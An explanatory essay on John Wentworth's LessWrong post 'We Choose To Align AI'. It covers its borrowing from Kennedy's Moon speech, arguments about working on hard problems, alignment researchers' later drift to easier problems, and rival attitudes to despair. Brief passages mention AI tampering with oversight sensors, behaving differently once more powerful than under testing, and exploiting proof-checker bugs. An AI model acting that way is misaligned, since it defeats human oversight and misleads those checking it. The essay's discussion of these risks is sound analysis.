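# John Wentworth's "We Choose To Align AI"

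## What is "We Choose To Align AI", and what does it take from Kennedy?

"We Choose To Align AI" is a short post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, published on the online forum LessWrong on 1 January 2022. Wentworth takes the best-known sentence of President John F. Kennedy's 1962 speech about landing on the Moon and replaces going to the Moon with aligning AI. He uses Kennedy's phrases as headings, and under them he explains why he works on the problem and when he wants it solved by.

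AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want, including systems more capable than people. Some researchers define it narrowly, so that an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, even if it fails or the operator wants the wrong things. Wentworth has a broader goal, an AI that learns human values correctly and acts on them. He thinks human survival is at stake, and writes that if people solve some easier problem instead, reality will "wipe us all out anyway".

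LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people who want to reason better and correct for human biases. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the site in 2009, and much of the early writing on alignment appeared there. Authors on LessWrong often begin with an "epistemic status", which tells readers how far to trust what follows. Wentworth's reads "Epistemic status: poetry", so it would be unfair to judge every sentence of the post as analysis. Still, he means some of it literally, such as when he asks himself whether his schedule is doable and answers yes, or when he says that the problem is important and relatively neglected.

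### Wentworth and his research

Wentworth worked for himself when he wrote the post. He recounts how he started in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a guide for newcomers that he had written by November 2021. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried a few things, and received his first research grant in late 2019. When he wrote the guide, he was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, and published most of his work on LessWrong. He thought the field suited people outside institutions because it was pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers did not yet agree on its basic questions and methods. There was no standard agenda for newcomers to learn, so they lost little by having to invent their own.

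Wentworth's own agenda concerns agency, roughly what it is for a system to have goals and act on them. In *The Plan*, an overview of his research priorities, he asks whether an *E. coli* bacterium has a model of the world, and how to find out what a trained neural network wants, if anything. He spends most of his effort on abstraction, because people care about trees, cars and other people rather than the quantum fields underneath. Aligning an AI with human values requires a way to find the matching concepts inside the AI. Under Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, such matches exist because different minds studying the same world arrive at largely the same high-level concepts.

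He illustrates the idea with a gas in a box. The molecules collide chaotically, and each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their motion. After a short time, the only initial knowledge that still helps with prediction is of quantities that collisions don't change, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Wentworth (2025) points out in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that this holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, so all of them have reason to think about gases in those terms. He and David Lorell have formalized part of this mathematically. Their *Natural Latents* (2025) describes variables that account for all the relationships between separate parts of the world and that an observer can recover from different parts taken separately. Wentworth and Lorell show that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent's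 concept will translate into another agent's terms.

Wentworth writes "we" as President Kennedy did, but few people do this kind of work. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the whole area has between one and ten full-time researchers, and lists Wentworth first.

### Kennedy's speech at Rice University

Kennedy spoke on 12 September 1962 in the football stadium of Rice University in Houston, before about 40,000 people, many of them first-year students and schoolchildren. He had already asked Congress, on 25 May 1961, to commit the country to a Moon landing before the decade was out. NASA's *60 Years Ago*, a history of the occasion, describes the Rice speech as a renewal of that commitment, made during a two-day tour of space facilities.

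He had reasons to renew it. The Soviet Union had put the first man into orbit in April 1961, and in August 1962 it launched two crewed spacecraft within a day of each other. The programme was also expensive, and Kennedy wanted the public to accept the cost. In the speech, printed in full in BBC Science Focus' *We choose to go to the Moon*, he puts the space budget at $5.4 billion a year, three times what it had been in January 1961, and warns that it will rise. The JFK Library's *Address at Rice University on the Nation's Space Effort* describes his theme as the need for the United States to lead the world in space exploration.

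Ted Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, wrote the speech with contributions from NASA, the State Department and the Bureau of the Budget. According to Abigail Malangone, an archivist who has described the drafts for the Kennedy Library, the famous line began in NASA's contribution and Sorensen reworked it. His first version already said the country would go "not because that will be easy, but because it will be hard", the contrast that Wentworth would borrow. It also included the willingness to accept the challenge, the refusal to postpone it and the intention to win.

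In the stadium, Kennedy used the line to answer doubters. He asked on their behalf why the Moon was the goal, and replied that they might as well ask why people climb the highest mountain, or why someone had flown the Atlantic 35 years before. He then added a joke about a football rivalry, "Why does Rice play Texas?", which he had pencilled in himself. The cheering nearly drowned out Kennedy's statement of the choice to go to the Moon "in this decade and do the other things", because they were hard and because the goal would "organise and measure the best of our energies and skills".

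Difficulty is only one of Kennedy's reasons for going to the moon. In the speech he also cites new knowledge, jobs in Houston and, above all, rivalry, since he thought the United States could help keep space peaceful only if it was pre-eminent there. Wentworth takes one sentence from the speech and leaves out these other reasons and the budget.

The sentence is famous partly because of what happened later. Malangone finds that the speech went relatively unnoticed in 1962, with no apparent increase in mail to the White House and no responses in Sorensen's files. Apollo 11 landed the first people on the Moon in July 1969, within Kennedy's deadline. Wentworth's readers know that Kennedy's promise came true, so when Wentworth borrows the words, he also borrows the confidence that success gave them.

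### The post, phrase by phrase

Wentworth splits Kennedy's sentence into six pieces and uses them as headings, in capitals and in their original order. Most of the post is under the second and third headings, and by the end he adds almost nothing to Kennedy's words.

Under the first heading, "We choose to align AI in this decade and do the other things", Wentworth sets the date. He answers the question of whether he thinks it doable with "Yes. Also fuck you", presumably aimed at anyone about to object. He then turns to "the other things", a phrase Kennedy left vague. It is missing from the first draft of Kennedy's speech as Malangone quotes it, and coming straight after the mountain, the Atlantic and the football game, it seems to mean hard undertakings in general. Wentworth makes it specific. Since he is already shooting for a metaphorical moon, he writes, he might as well add aging, which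 also "seems doable by 2030". He offers no argument for this and does not come back to it.

Under "Not because they are easy, but because they are hard", Wentworth explains what draws him to alignment. He contrasts himself with effective altruists, who try to do the most good per unit of effort. They compare problems by how much is at stake (importance), how few people are working on them (neglectedness), and how much progress extra work would bring (tractability). Wentworth considers alignment hugely important and still relatively neglected, "but tractability is… um… not". Low tractability counts against a problem by these criteria, but the difficulty is what attracts him, and he admits that he is "not really an EA, at heart".

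The third heading is "Because that goal will serve to organize the best of our skills and energies". Kennedy had said "organise and measure", and "energies and skills". The changes are probably slips of memory, though dropping "measure" suits Wentworth, who argues in *The Plan* that improving AI systems on the available measures of alignment would not bring anyone meaningfully closer to actual alignment. Here he asks why a person who likes hard problems should choose this one over, say, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved. He answers that mathematicians can always switch to an easier related problem and call the result progress. With alignment, he thinks, people will eventually have to face the real problem, and a solution to a different one will not work. That makes alignment a Schelling point, an option people settle on without talking to each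 other because each expects the others to pick it. He can organise his efforts around it and expect other researchers to do the same.

Wentworth's comments get shorter after this. His response to "Because that challenge is one we are willing to accept" is "Damn straight." He follows "One we are unwilling to postpone" with a single sentence reminding readers that time is limited and that nobody knows how much is left. The post ends with "And one we intend to win," without comment.

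### What "in this decade" means

Wentworth takes Kennedy's "in this decade" to mean before 1970, not before 1972. The speech supports this reading. Kennedy later says that the landing "will be done in the decade of the '60s", and then that it will happen before the end of the decade. Wentworth sets his own deadline for aligning AI the same way. In the post, published on New Year's Day, he writes, "I don't mean before 2032. I mean before 2030." He adds that it might happen sooner if things go well.

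That gave him exactly eight years. Kennedy at Rice had a little over seven, on a programme already under way.

The date is a target, not a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive. In *The Plan*, Wentworth gives a median of "maybe 10-15 years" until AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level, and calls the figure a gut estimate. Counted from the start of 2022, that runs from 2032 to 2037, so the deadline in the post falls some years before his median. The deadline seems to come from Kennedy's phrase and the calendar rather than from this estimate. "Doable" also does not mean "likely", although in *The Plan* he puts the odds of his research programme working in time at better than even.

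Wentworth is less exact about what has to happen by 2030. Kennedy's goal was to land a man on the Moon and bring him back safely, and anyone with a television could see whether it had been met. Wentworth never defines an aligned AI in the post or names a result that would show the job was finished. The nearest thing to a definition is his aim in *The Plan*, ambitious value learning, which means building an AI that "correctly learns human values and optimizes for them". But the same document lists questions that he thinks nobody yet knows how to frame, including what human values even are.

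### What Wentworth sets himself against

The post's tone is so combative that readers can easily misremember what it is directed against. Wentworth draws two contrasts, both under the heading about easy and hard things.

Wentworth contrasts eagerness with fear. He writes that most people who think seriously about alignment for the first time "freak out", and that most who then look at their own means of dealing with it despair. Tears are common. There is no ready solution for them to help carry out, and even working out how to help is difficult. A person who wants the challenge reacts to the same facts differently: "Good; this problem is worthy." Wentworth describes the part of himself that sees a rickety ladder going down thirty feet into a dark tunnel and wants to climb down it. He calls wanting the challenge "a load-bearing pillar of sanity" for people in the field, a generalisation he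 bases on the effective altruists he has met.

Wentworth also contrasts seeking a challenge with picking easy wins. When he comes across an easy win, he may take it quickly or point it out to someone else, but easy wins aren't why he works on the problem. He has nothing against shortcuts either. He says that people in despair look for them because they want some hope, while people who enjoy the challenge want to know whether the problem is easy after all, so that they can solve it and go on to something else.

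Wentworth is enthusiastic about alignment, but he never criticizes people who work on it because they feel they must, and the word "duty" does not occur in the post. He even writes that a core part of the problem's appeal is that "we don't have the option of just walking away."

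## Is difficulty a good reason to work on a problem?

Difficulty counts heavily against a problem when effective altruists roughly estimate how much good one more person would do by working on it. Their usual method multiplies numbers for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good that a full solution would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the current effort would solve. Neglectedness is the proportion by which one more person increases the existing effort, so a newcomer adds 1% to a group of 100 and 0.01% to a group of 10,000.

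Here are two problems with invented numbers:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a full solution | 1,000 units | 100 units |
| Share solved by doubling the effort | 1% | 50% |
| People already working on it | 100 | 10,000 |
| Good done by one more person | 1,000 × 0.01 × 1/100 = 0.1 | 100 × 0.5 × 1/10,000 = 0.005 |

Problem A is 50 times less tractable, but it is also 10 times as important and 100 times as neglected, so one more person does 20 times as much good by working on it. Alignment, as Wentworth describes it, resembles A. An effective altruist could therefore agree with him about how hard alignment is and still tell him to work on it.

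That would be a reason to work on A despite its difficulty, though. If doubling the effort solved half of A, as it does with B, one more person would do 5 units of good instead of 0.1. If it solved only 0.05% of A, the two problems would tie. Hard problems may be neglected because they frighten people away, but the method already counts that under neglectedness, and an easier problem with as few people working on it would score higher still. Difficulty itself can only lower the product, so "because they are hard" has to be a different kind of reason.

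The most charitable reading is that Wentworth is giving a reason that applies to him in particular. The calculation assumes an average newcomer, but people differ. Suppose someone who loves hard problems gets five times as much done on A as the average person, but only half as much on B because it bores them. The figures become 0.5 for A and 0.0025 for B, and A's lead grows from 20 times to 200. Effective altruists call this personal fit and usually include it when they give career advice. On this reading, difficulty is a good reason for Wentworth to work on a problem, but a bad one for someone who works best with quick results.

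Personal fit can't make a worthless problem worth working on, because it only multiplies the value the problem already has. Wentworth raises such a case when he asks why he shouldn't calculate bits of Chaitin's constant, since "we know that's hard". The constant is the probability that a computer program written by tossing coins will eventually stop. Finding its binary digits means working out which programs stop, and no general method can do that. Any consistent set of axioms can settle only finitely many of the digits, so past some point the task is impossible. The early digits would in principle encode the answers to many open questions in mathematics, but anyone calculating them would have to answer those questions first. If Wentworth wanted difficulty above all, calculating the digits would suit him better than alignment.

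### Swapping the problem for an easier one

Wentworth's reply depends on his contrast with mathematics, where people can swap a hard problem for an easier one. If they can't prove the Riemann hypothesis, he writes, they pick a similar-looking function and prove things about that. He grants that this is sometimes real progress, but at other times people end up Goodharting, which means optimising a stand-in for a goal until it no longer tracks the goal.

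Wentworth thinks researchers are stuck with the original problem because the outcome will depend on alignment itself. Each can expect the others to be stuck with it too, which makes the problem a Schelling point. The economist Thomas Schelling, after whom the idea is named, asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two hadn't agreed on a place. Grand Central Terminal was a popular answer, since each person could guess that the other would think of it.

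The last step of the argument doesn't follow. If swapping the problem for an easier one leads to disaster, researchers as a group have an excellent reason not to do it, but nothing prevents any one of them from doing it. A researcher with no results faces the next grant application alone within months, while the test may be years away and everyone will take it together. Someone who moves to an easier problem is in no more danger from AI than the colleagues who stay.

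Switching to an easier problem is also harder to notice in alignment than in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, so nobody mistakes a theorem about another function for a proof of it. Without such a statement, an alignment researcher can work on an easier version of the problem and sincerely call it alignment.

### What Wentworth thought had happened by 2024

Three years later, in a December 2024 postmortem called *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth concluded that most of the field had turned to easy problems instead of those that might decide whether people survive. He calls this "streetlighting", after the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He writes that he had hoped the field would settle on shared questions and methods and then progress faster, but that this hope is "basically dead".

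Wentworth explains it partly by selection. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice picks eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. She learns why it is hard, realises she is making no progress, and leaves to work on governance. Bob picks debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most of the people who remain will be working on easy things, whether or not they are useful.

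The other part is what Wentworth calls flinching away. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds how to manage without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to an easier version of the problem. Afterwards, she may justify this by saying that her version is a useful step, or that it will make near-term AI safe enough to solve the rest.

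Wentworth had said in the 2022 post that alignment would prevent this kind of drift to other problems. The later essay is weak evidence that the drift happened, because he takes it as given and says he isn't trying to persuade doubters. He blames recruitment through effective altruist student clubs, which he thinks bring in ordinary science undergraduates without the necessary skill. A commenter writing from the perspective of MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, replied that undergraduates made up only about 20% of its recent scholars, which counts against this explanation. But another commenter, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over two years, shared Wentworth's impression that the vast majority were doing comfortable work.

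Wentworth had also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about what keeps a person working on the hard problem. In the 2022 post, part of him is eager to climb a cliff with no clear way up. In the 2024 essay, the people who stay are those who can see footholds, which he thinks takes roughly the knowledge of a physics postdoc. He explains in the comments that he mostly means the applied mathematics such people know, since footholds tend to come from borrowing a tool that worked elsewhere. He adds that people can learn most of this alone, and that those who fail usually do so for lack of motivation. This supports a modest form of the argument from personal fit. A taste for hard problems may carry someone through the years of study, but it isn't enough to make progress without that study.

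### The case for easier problems

Many alignment researchers experiment on existing AI systems and improve their methods bit by bit, and they deny that this is streetlighting. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nearly all progress in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, came from experiments, hacks and intuition, with little help from sophisticated theory. It expects alignment to go the same way. One of Wentworth's commenters was harsher, calling theoretical work on the supposedly hard parts "a castle in the clouds" and arguing that the field's worst mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models.

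Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, gave a subtler reply. He pointed out that for years critics said neural networks only matched surface patterns and that making them bigger brought nobody closer to real intelligence. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws, which showed that such models improve predictably with size. Both turned out to be important steps toward more capable AI. Gao thinks that interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, could be a similar first step or a dead end, and that nobody can yet tell which.

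Wentworth mostly agreed with him about interpretability and doesn't count it among the incremental work he was criticizing. He said the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if people had about ten times as long as they seem to have. This is a large concession, because it means that part of their disagreement is about time. He also suggested judging a simplification by whether the work will still be relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem and other things have changed in ways they can't foresee. This is the right question, though Gao's examples suggest that people often get the answer wrong.

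The strongest objection to the 2022 argument came from a commenter who pointed out that Wentworth's essay links to several lists of the core hard problems, and that the lists are all different. If theorists disagree about what the hard parts are, most of them must be wrong, and the stubborn ones may spend years on something irrelevant or doomed. The commenter guessed that such perseverance had set the field back about as much as streetlighting. The disagreement is also a problem for the Schelling point, which requires people to know where to meet, as Schelling's strangers knew where to find Grand Central.

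A taste for difficulty makes this danger worse. Alice was right to leave when she saw she was getting nowhere, but someone who loved the challenge might have stayed for ten years. A later review of the essay argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is people correctly choosing problems by tractability, the criterion he set aside in 2022.

The value of the easier work depends largely on whether people get one chance to align AI or many. If AI systems go wrong in small, visible ways first, people can fix each failure and test their work on today's systems as they go. If a system's faults can stay hidden until it is too powerful to correct, good results on earlier tests may mean very little. Wentworth writes as if there will be only one chance. He may be right, but he doesn't argue for this in the post.

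### The Riemann hypothesis after the proof

When Wentworth asked why he shouldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis instead, it had been unproven since 1859. The hypothesis states that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write arguments precisely enough for a computer to check.

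Work on easier problems contributed a good deal to the proof. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge calls his argument a descendant of one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's argument settles the corresponding question for function fields, where it is much easier. Alpöge also says that he and Claude started from two ideas that they had seen together in a "toy setting". The function-field version is the kind of substitute that Wentworth describes, a similar-looking function that mathematicians can prove things about. In this case, work on the substitute helped solve the original problem decades later.

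Other substitutes brought smaller gains. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. A month before the full proof, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis. Mathematicians could spend more than 160 years collecting such results because nobody was harmed while the main question stayed open. Wentworth worries that people don't have time to do the same with alignment.

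The proof also shows how much easier it is to finish a problem when people can check the answer. Volunteers certified the proof within about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists four conditions that it met. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people ran the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code was the same as the vetted statement. Several separate programs checked the steps of the proof.

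Anyone who tried to certify an aligned AI in this way would be stuck at the first condition, because there is no agreed statement of what the AI has to satisfy. The last condition would also be a problem. Unlike a proof, which covers every case, tests of an AI's behaviour cover only the cases somebody tried, and an AI that behaves well in all of them might act differently once it has more power.

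Alignment researchers have nothing comparable to a verified proof checker, and even in mathematics people worry about Goodharting. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that as AI wrote longer proofs, some people wondered whether it might exploit a bug in the checker instead of doing the mathematics. He had never seen an AI agent try this unless someone had asked it to. But people were finding more bugs than before, so he built a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and the volunteers used it on Alpöge's code.

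In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, writes that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If he is right, problems with checkable answers will keep getting solved while alignment lags behind, and people will have less time to work on it. He adds that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. People evidently judge difficulty badly, which is one more reason not to choose a problem based on it.

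Some philosophers deny that the proof is much of an achievement. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. Whether or not they are right about mathematics, their argument gives no reason to doubt the hypothesis, because the checkers have settled that it is true. A similar complaint about an AI system would be far more serious, because without a checker people would have little to rely on except their own understanding of why the system was safe.

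Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis, and he writes that it is natural to feel that the proof is an end, in his case "a loss of a principal guiding light". This sense of loss is a drawback of loving a problem for its difficulty. Wentworth would be glad to find alignment easy, so the challenge seems to matter less to him than solving the problem.

### What Kennedy had and Wentworth lacks

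One reader of the 2022 post objected that Kennedy's Moon landing was the goal of a propaganda war between two superpowers, and so had "basically infinite money thrown at it". The reader added that inspiring speeches are fine but are better with funding and government authority behind them.

Apollo cost about $26 billion between 1960 and 1973, or more than $250 billion in 2020 prices. At its peak, the programme employed around 400,000 people, and NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget. In 2020 prices, Apollo's budget would pay for well over two million years of independent research at Wentworth's income of about $90,000 a year.

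The rivalry also gave Kennedy a reason to prefer a hard goal. In April 1961 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised Vice President Lyndon Johnson that the United States had an excellent chance of landing people on the Moon before the Soviet Union. An easier target would have favoured the Soviets, but a landing needed rockets about ten times as powerful as the ones they then had, so their lead would count for less. An easy feat would also have earned little prestige. Wentworth has no equivalent reason to prefer difficulty, because solving alignment the hard way brings no extra benefit.

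Competition with the Soviet Union funded the Moon landing itself, but competition between AI companies mainly funds more capable AI, which brings Wentworth's test closer. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win that race and also needs a safety strategy. This executive consults two experts and adopts the views of the one whose theory can be stretched to permit racing.

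An Apollo-sized budget wouldn't be enough by itself, either. NASA's engineers knew the physics and could tell a contractor how much thrust an engine had to produce, but nobody can yet write such a specification for an aligned AI. And if Wentworth is right about how funders choose whom to support, much of the money would go to people like Bob.

When Kennedy said "we choose", he could ask Congress for the money and direct a government agency to do the work. Wentworth can decide how to spend his own years, and announcing his decision makes it easier for people with similar tastes to find him, but he can't commit anyone else to his deadline or make an AI company wait. His best example of such people is the crowd at ILIAD, an alignment theory conference, where he thought most attendees could see ways to attack the hard problems.

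## How did readers respond, and does wanting a challenge prevent despair?

Readers on LessWrong liked the post but left few comments. In April 2025, GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the forum, showed it with 280 karma, a score based on readers' votes. That score ranked it 42nd among the 5,330 posts of 2022. It had 16 comments, and only one other post in the year's top 50 had fewer.

Karma mostly records how a post strikes people as they read it. Votes from established users count for more, but voters don't have to explain their votes or revisit them. In the Annual Review, users judge which posts still look valuable a year or more after publication. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 579 posts received preliminary votes in the first round. Posts with at least two votes could get a written review, and the 168 that got one went on to the final ballot, where 333 people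 voted. They could vote against a post or give it roughly +1 if they thought it was good, +4 if important and +9 if extremely important.

Wentworth's post ranked 92nd of the 161 posts that ended with a positive score. The published list shows it at 91 because it counts from zero. LessWrong celebrated only the top 50.

Another of Wentworth's 2022 posts, "What Are You Tracking In Your Head?", had 287 karma, only seven points more than "We Choose To Align AI", and came 19th in the Review, so his name doesn't explain the drop. That post is about the extra information that experts keep in mind while they work, an idea a reader can still be using a year later, whereas a rallying post has most of its effect in the first few minutes. Someone who felt braver after reading "We Choose To Align AI" on New Year's Day 2022 may have upvoted it at once and had nothing to report by the time of the Review.

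The post received one review, the minimum needed to reach the ballot. The reviewer gave it +4 and called its attitude "a better spirit with which to accomplish great and important tasks" than most they saw around them. They praised the mood without mentioning the deadline or the argument about easier problems, which is reasonable for a post labelled as poetry.

### The comments

Most commenters shared the post's enthusiasm. One wrote "Yeah! Let's do this!" Another responded to Wentworth's image of climbing down a rickety ladder into the dark. This commenter asked alignment researchers to avoid real ladders and cliffs, in case an accident on a weekend trip made an AI catastrophe more likely. Others shared inspiring examples, such as the engineers in the film *Apollo 13* who improvise an air filter from mismatched parts, and the composer Christopher Tin's musical setting of Kennedy's speech.

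The most thoughtful of the friendly comments is about a line from the television series *The Newsroom*, in which a producer says journalists once did the news well because they "decided to". The commenter had mixed this up with Kennedy's "we choose" and found the combination motivating. They admitted that it might rest on an illusion about free will, especially for a whole group, but they liked leaving out the reasons and simply being the people who stepped up. Wentworth spends most of his post on reasons, so this reader took away something rather different from what he argued.

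Readers disagreed about the swearing. One commenter thought that following Kennedy with "fuck you" made Wentworth sound like a "truculent Reddit knuckle head" and told him to grow up. They later apologised for being harsher than necessary, but still found the mix of soaring rhetoric and coarse language jarring.

The commenter who objected that Kennedy had money and authority behind him was the only one to dispute the post's substance. They still thought alignment was poorly defined and intractable with current methods. Wentworth himself concedes that it is intractable, but the claim that it is poorly defined is more awkward for him because he has just set a deadline.

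### Does the attitude protect people?

Psychologists could test Wentworth's claim that wanting the challenge is "a load-bearing pillar of sanity" for people who work on alignment. He doesn't say how many effective altruists he bases this on or how he judged who was coping.

Wentworth could have seen this pattern even if wanting a challenge protected nobody from despair. The obvious reading is that it does protect people, so that when two people learn the same frightening facts, the one who enjoys hard problems stays calm enough to work.

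Suppose 100 people enter the field, 50 because they love the challenge and 50 because they feel they must. Half of each group falls into despair, so the attitude makes no difference. The 25 despairing challenge-lovers then leave because they no longer enjoy the work, while the 25 despairing people in the other group stay because they still feel they must. Among the 75 people Wentworth now meets, none of the 25 who love the challenge is in despair, but half of the other 50 are. Wanting the challenge therefore appears to prevent despair, but only because the challenge-lovers who despaired have left the field.

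The numbers are invented, but the problem is common wherever people study only those who stayed. Cause and effect may also run the other way. Despair tends to take away people's appetite for difficult things, so someone already coping badly is less likely to want a challenge.

Another reason Wentworth's own case is hard to interpret is that he was optimistic when he wrote the post, and a person who expects to succeed has less cause for despair, whether or not they enjoy the challenge. He has since become less optimistic and is still working on the problem, which is some evidence that enjoying the challenge helps, though only from one person.

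To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to ask newcomers about their attitude before the distress begins, follow them for a few years, and keep in touch with those who quit. Wentworth's premise that most newcomers freak out is also uncertain. In a later LessWrong discussion, a reader who had cried over the subject guessed that it hurt between 10% and 40% of AI researchers "pretty badly", but that guess is about working researchers rather than newcomers.

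### What psychologists have found

Psychologists have studied a distinction that sounds like Wentworth's. They describe a person facing a stressful task as being in a state of challenge if they think they have the resources to meet its demands, and in a state of threat if they think they don't. Under challenge, the heart pumps more blood and the blood vessels relax, while under threat the vessels stay tight. Behnke and Kaczmarek (2018) combined 19 studies of these responses, with about a thousand participants. People whose bodies showed the challenge pattern performed better, but the relationship was small.

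This supports Wentworth less than it first seems to. The studies measure performance on tasks that last minutes, such as giving a speech or taking a test, while Wentworth is writing about despair over years of work. The definitions of challenge don't match either. He says that people's present capabilities look "woefully inadequate" and that he likes the problem all the more for it, but a psychologist who took him at his word would expect him to feel threatened. Perhaps he does judge his resources to be sufficient, in which case the effect he credits to his love of difficulty may come from his confidence.

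Research on goals is closer to the post's other idea, that a hard goal will organise people's energies. Locke and Latham (2002) reviewed 35 years of this research. In the meta-analyses they cite, people with specific, difficult goals outperformed people told only to do their best by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. This means the average person with a hard goal did better than about 66% to 79% of those without one.

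Whether wanting a challenge prevents despair depends on conditions that alignment work meets poorly. People have to be committed to the goal and able to reach it, and they need feedback on their progress. Wentworth is committed, but his goal is difficult without being specific, and an alignment theorist may work for years without learning whether they are getting closer.

Hard goals can even hurt performance while people are still learning how to do a task. Kanfer and Ackerman (1989) had US Air Force trainees learn a simulated air traffic control job. Early in training, those with a specific, difficult target did worse than those just trying to do their best, apparently because thinking about the target took attention they needed to learn the rules. A field without agreed methods looks more like the start of that training than the end. A 2030 deadline might make its researchers work harder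 but distract them from finding out what work needs doing. The trainees had hours rather than years, though, so this is only a reason for caution.

None of these researchers studied people who think their work may decide whether humanity survives. Climate activists are a closer comparison. A member of the protest group Scientist Rebellion told LessWrong readers that depression had become a main threat to their movement, because some members were too depressed to act. The group responded with training, events and task forces. Members also asked themselves which useful activities they found rewarding and could keep up for another decade. The activist reported that this was working, and that people didn't need optimism to have the kind of hope that makes them act, nor did it even help.

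This is one participant's account and includes no figures, but it suggests that staying sane doesn't have to depend on temperament. Wentworth's advice is of little use to people who don't enjoy hard challenges, but a group can still change its workload and the support it gives them.

### Two other attitudes

On 1 April 2022, three months after Wentworth's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky offered readers a competing attitude in "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He had co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was then doing alignment research. He writes that humanity isn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard", and that people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He meant most of this, even though he published it on April Fools' Day. According to a comment he endorsed, the only jokes were the title and the final answer, which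 pretends that the rest was a joke.

Yudkowsky isn't telling people to stop. He defines dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds is worth one point. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. Doubling the odds raises the chance to only about 0.2%, but ten doublings would raise it to about 51%. The tenth doubling adds far more to the chance of survival than the first, but Yudkowsky's scale counts them equally, so someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless can still see that their work counts.

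Yudkowsky also wants people to be honest with themselves. A researcher with a doubtful plan may reason that everyone is dead if it fails, so they might as well assume it will work. He objects that people rarely stop at one such assumption. If someone makes three, each with a 20% chance of being true, they are planning for a world that has less than a 1% chance of being the real one. He thinks any real opportunity will go to people who kept looking at the world as it was.

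*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains the problem Yudkowsky was trying to solve. People who think that nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, even when some actions are clearly better than others. Ideally, they would change their psychology so that long odds no longer had this effect, but people who try this have a poor record. Yudkowsky instead changes the goal to one that people can reach. Wentworth already has the psychology, but he doesn't explain how anyone else could acquire it.

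Many readers hated the new goal. One, who posts as AI_WAIFU, replied that "on an emotional level, it's tantamount to giving up", and doubted that they would fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a future they wanted. Five days after Yudkowsky's post, Jeffrey Ladish (2022) proposed a replacement in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. The phrase comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. A good player with only one out stops trying to limit the damage and plays so that drawing that card will win the game.

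Ladish thinks his strategy differs from Yudkowsky's only in mood. "Dying with dignity" makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, while "playing to your outs" makes him think of someone careful and engaged. He was very confident that "dying with dignity" was a bad phrase for him, but much less sure that the other would suit everyone. He also says a leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that Yudkowsky's constant message of failure had hurt their motivation.

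Commenters found a weakness in the metaphor. A Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody has a comparable list of outs for AI, so people who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. One commenter imagined a hundred people doing this without shared leadership and expected them to work at cross-purposes. Ladish admitted he didn't know of any outs, but he was working on things an out might require and hoping somebody would find one.

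Wentworth's attitude lets a person who enjoys the problem start on it without first settling how likely humanity is to survive, or pretending to know which plan could work. But it also gives them less guidance. Yudkowsky warns his readers about comfortable assumptions, and Ladish tells his to check that an out is real. Wentworth offers no similar test for whether a challenge is worth taking on, apart from insisting that it be the original problem.

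Readers argued far more about Yudkowsky's post than about the other two:

| Post | Karma, April 2025 | Comments | Annual Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We Choose To Align AI" | 280 | 16 | 92nd |
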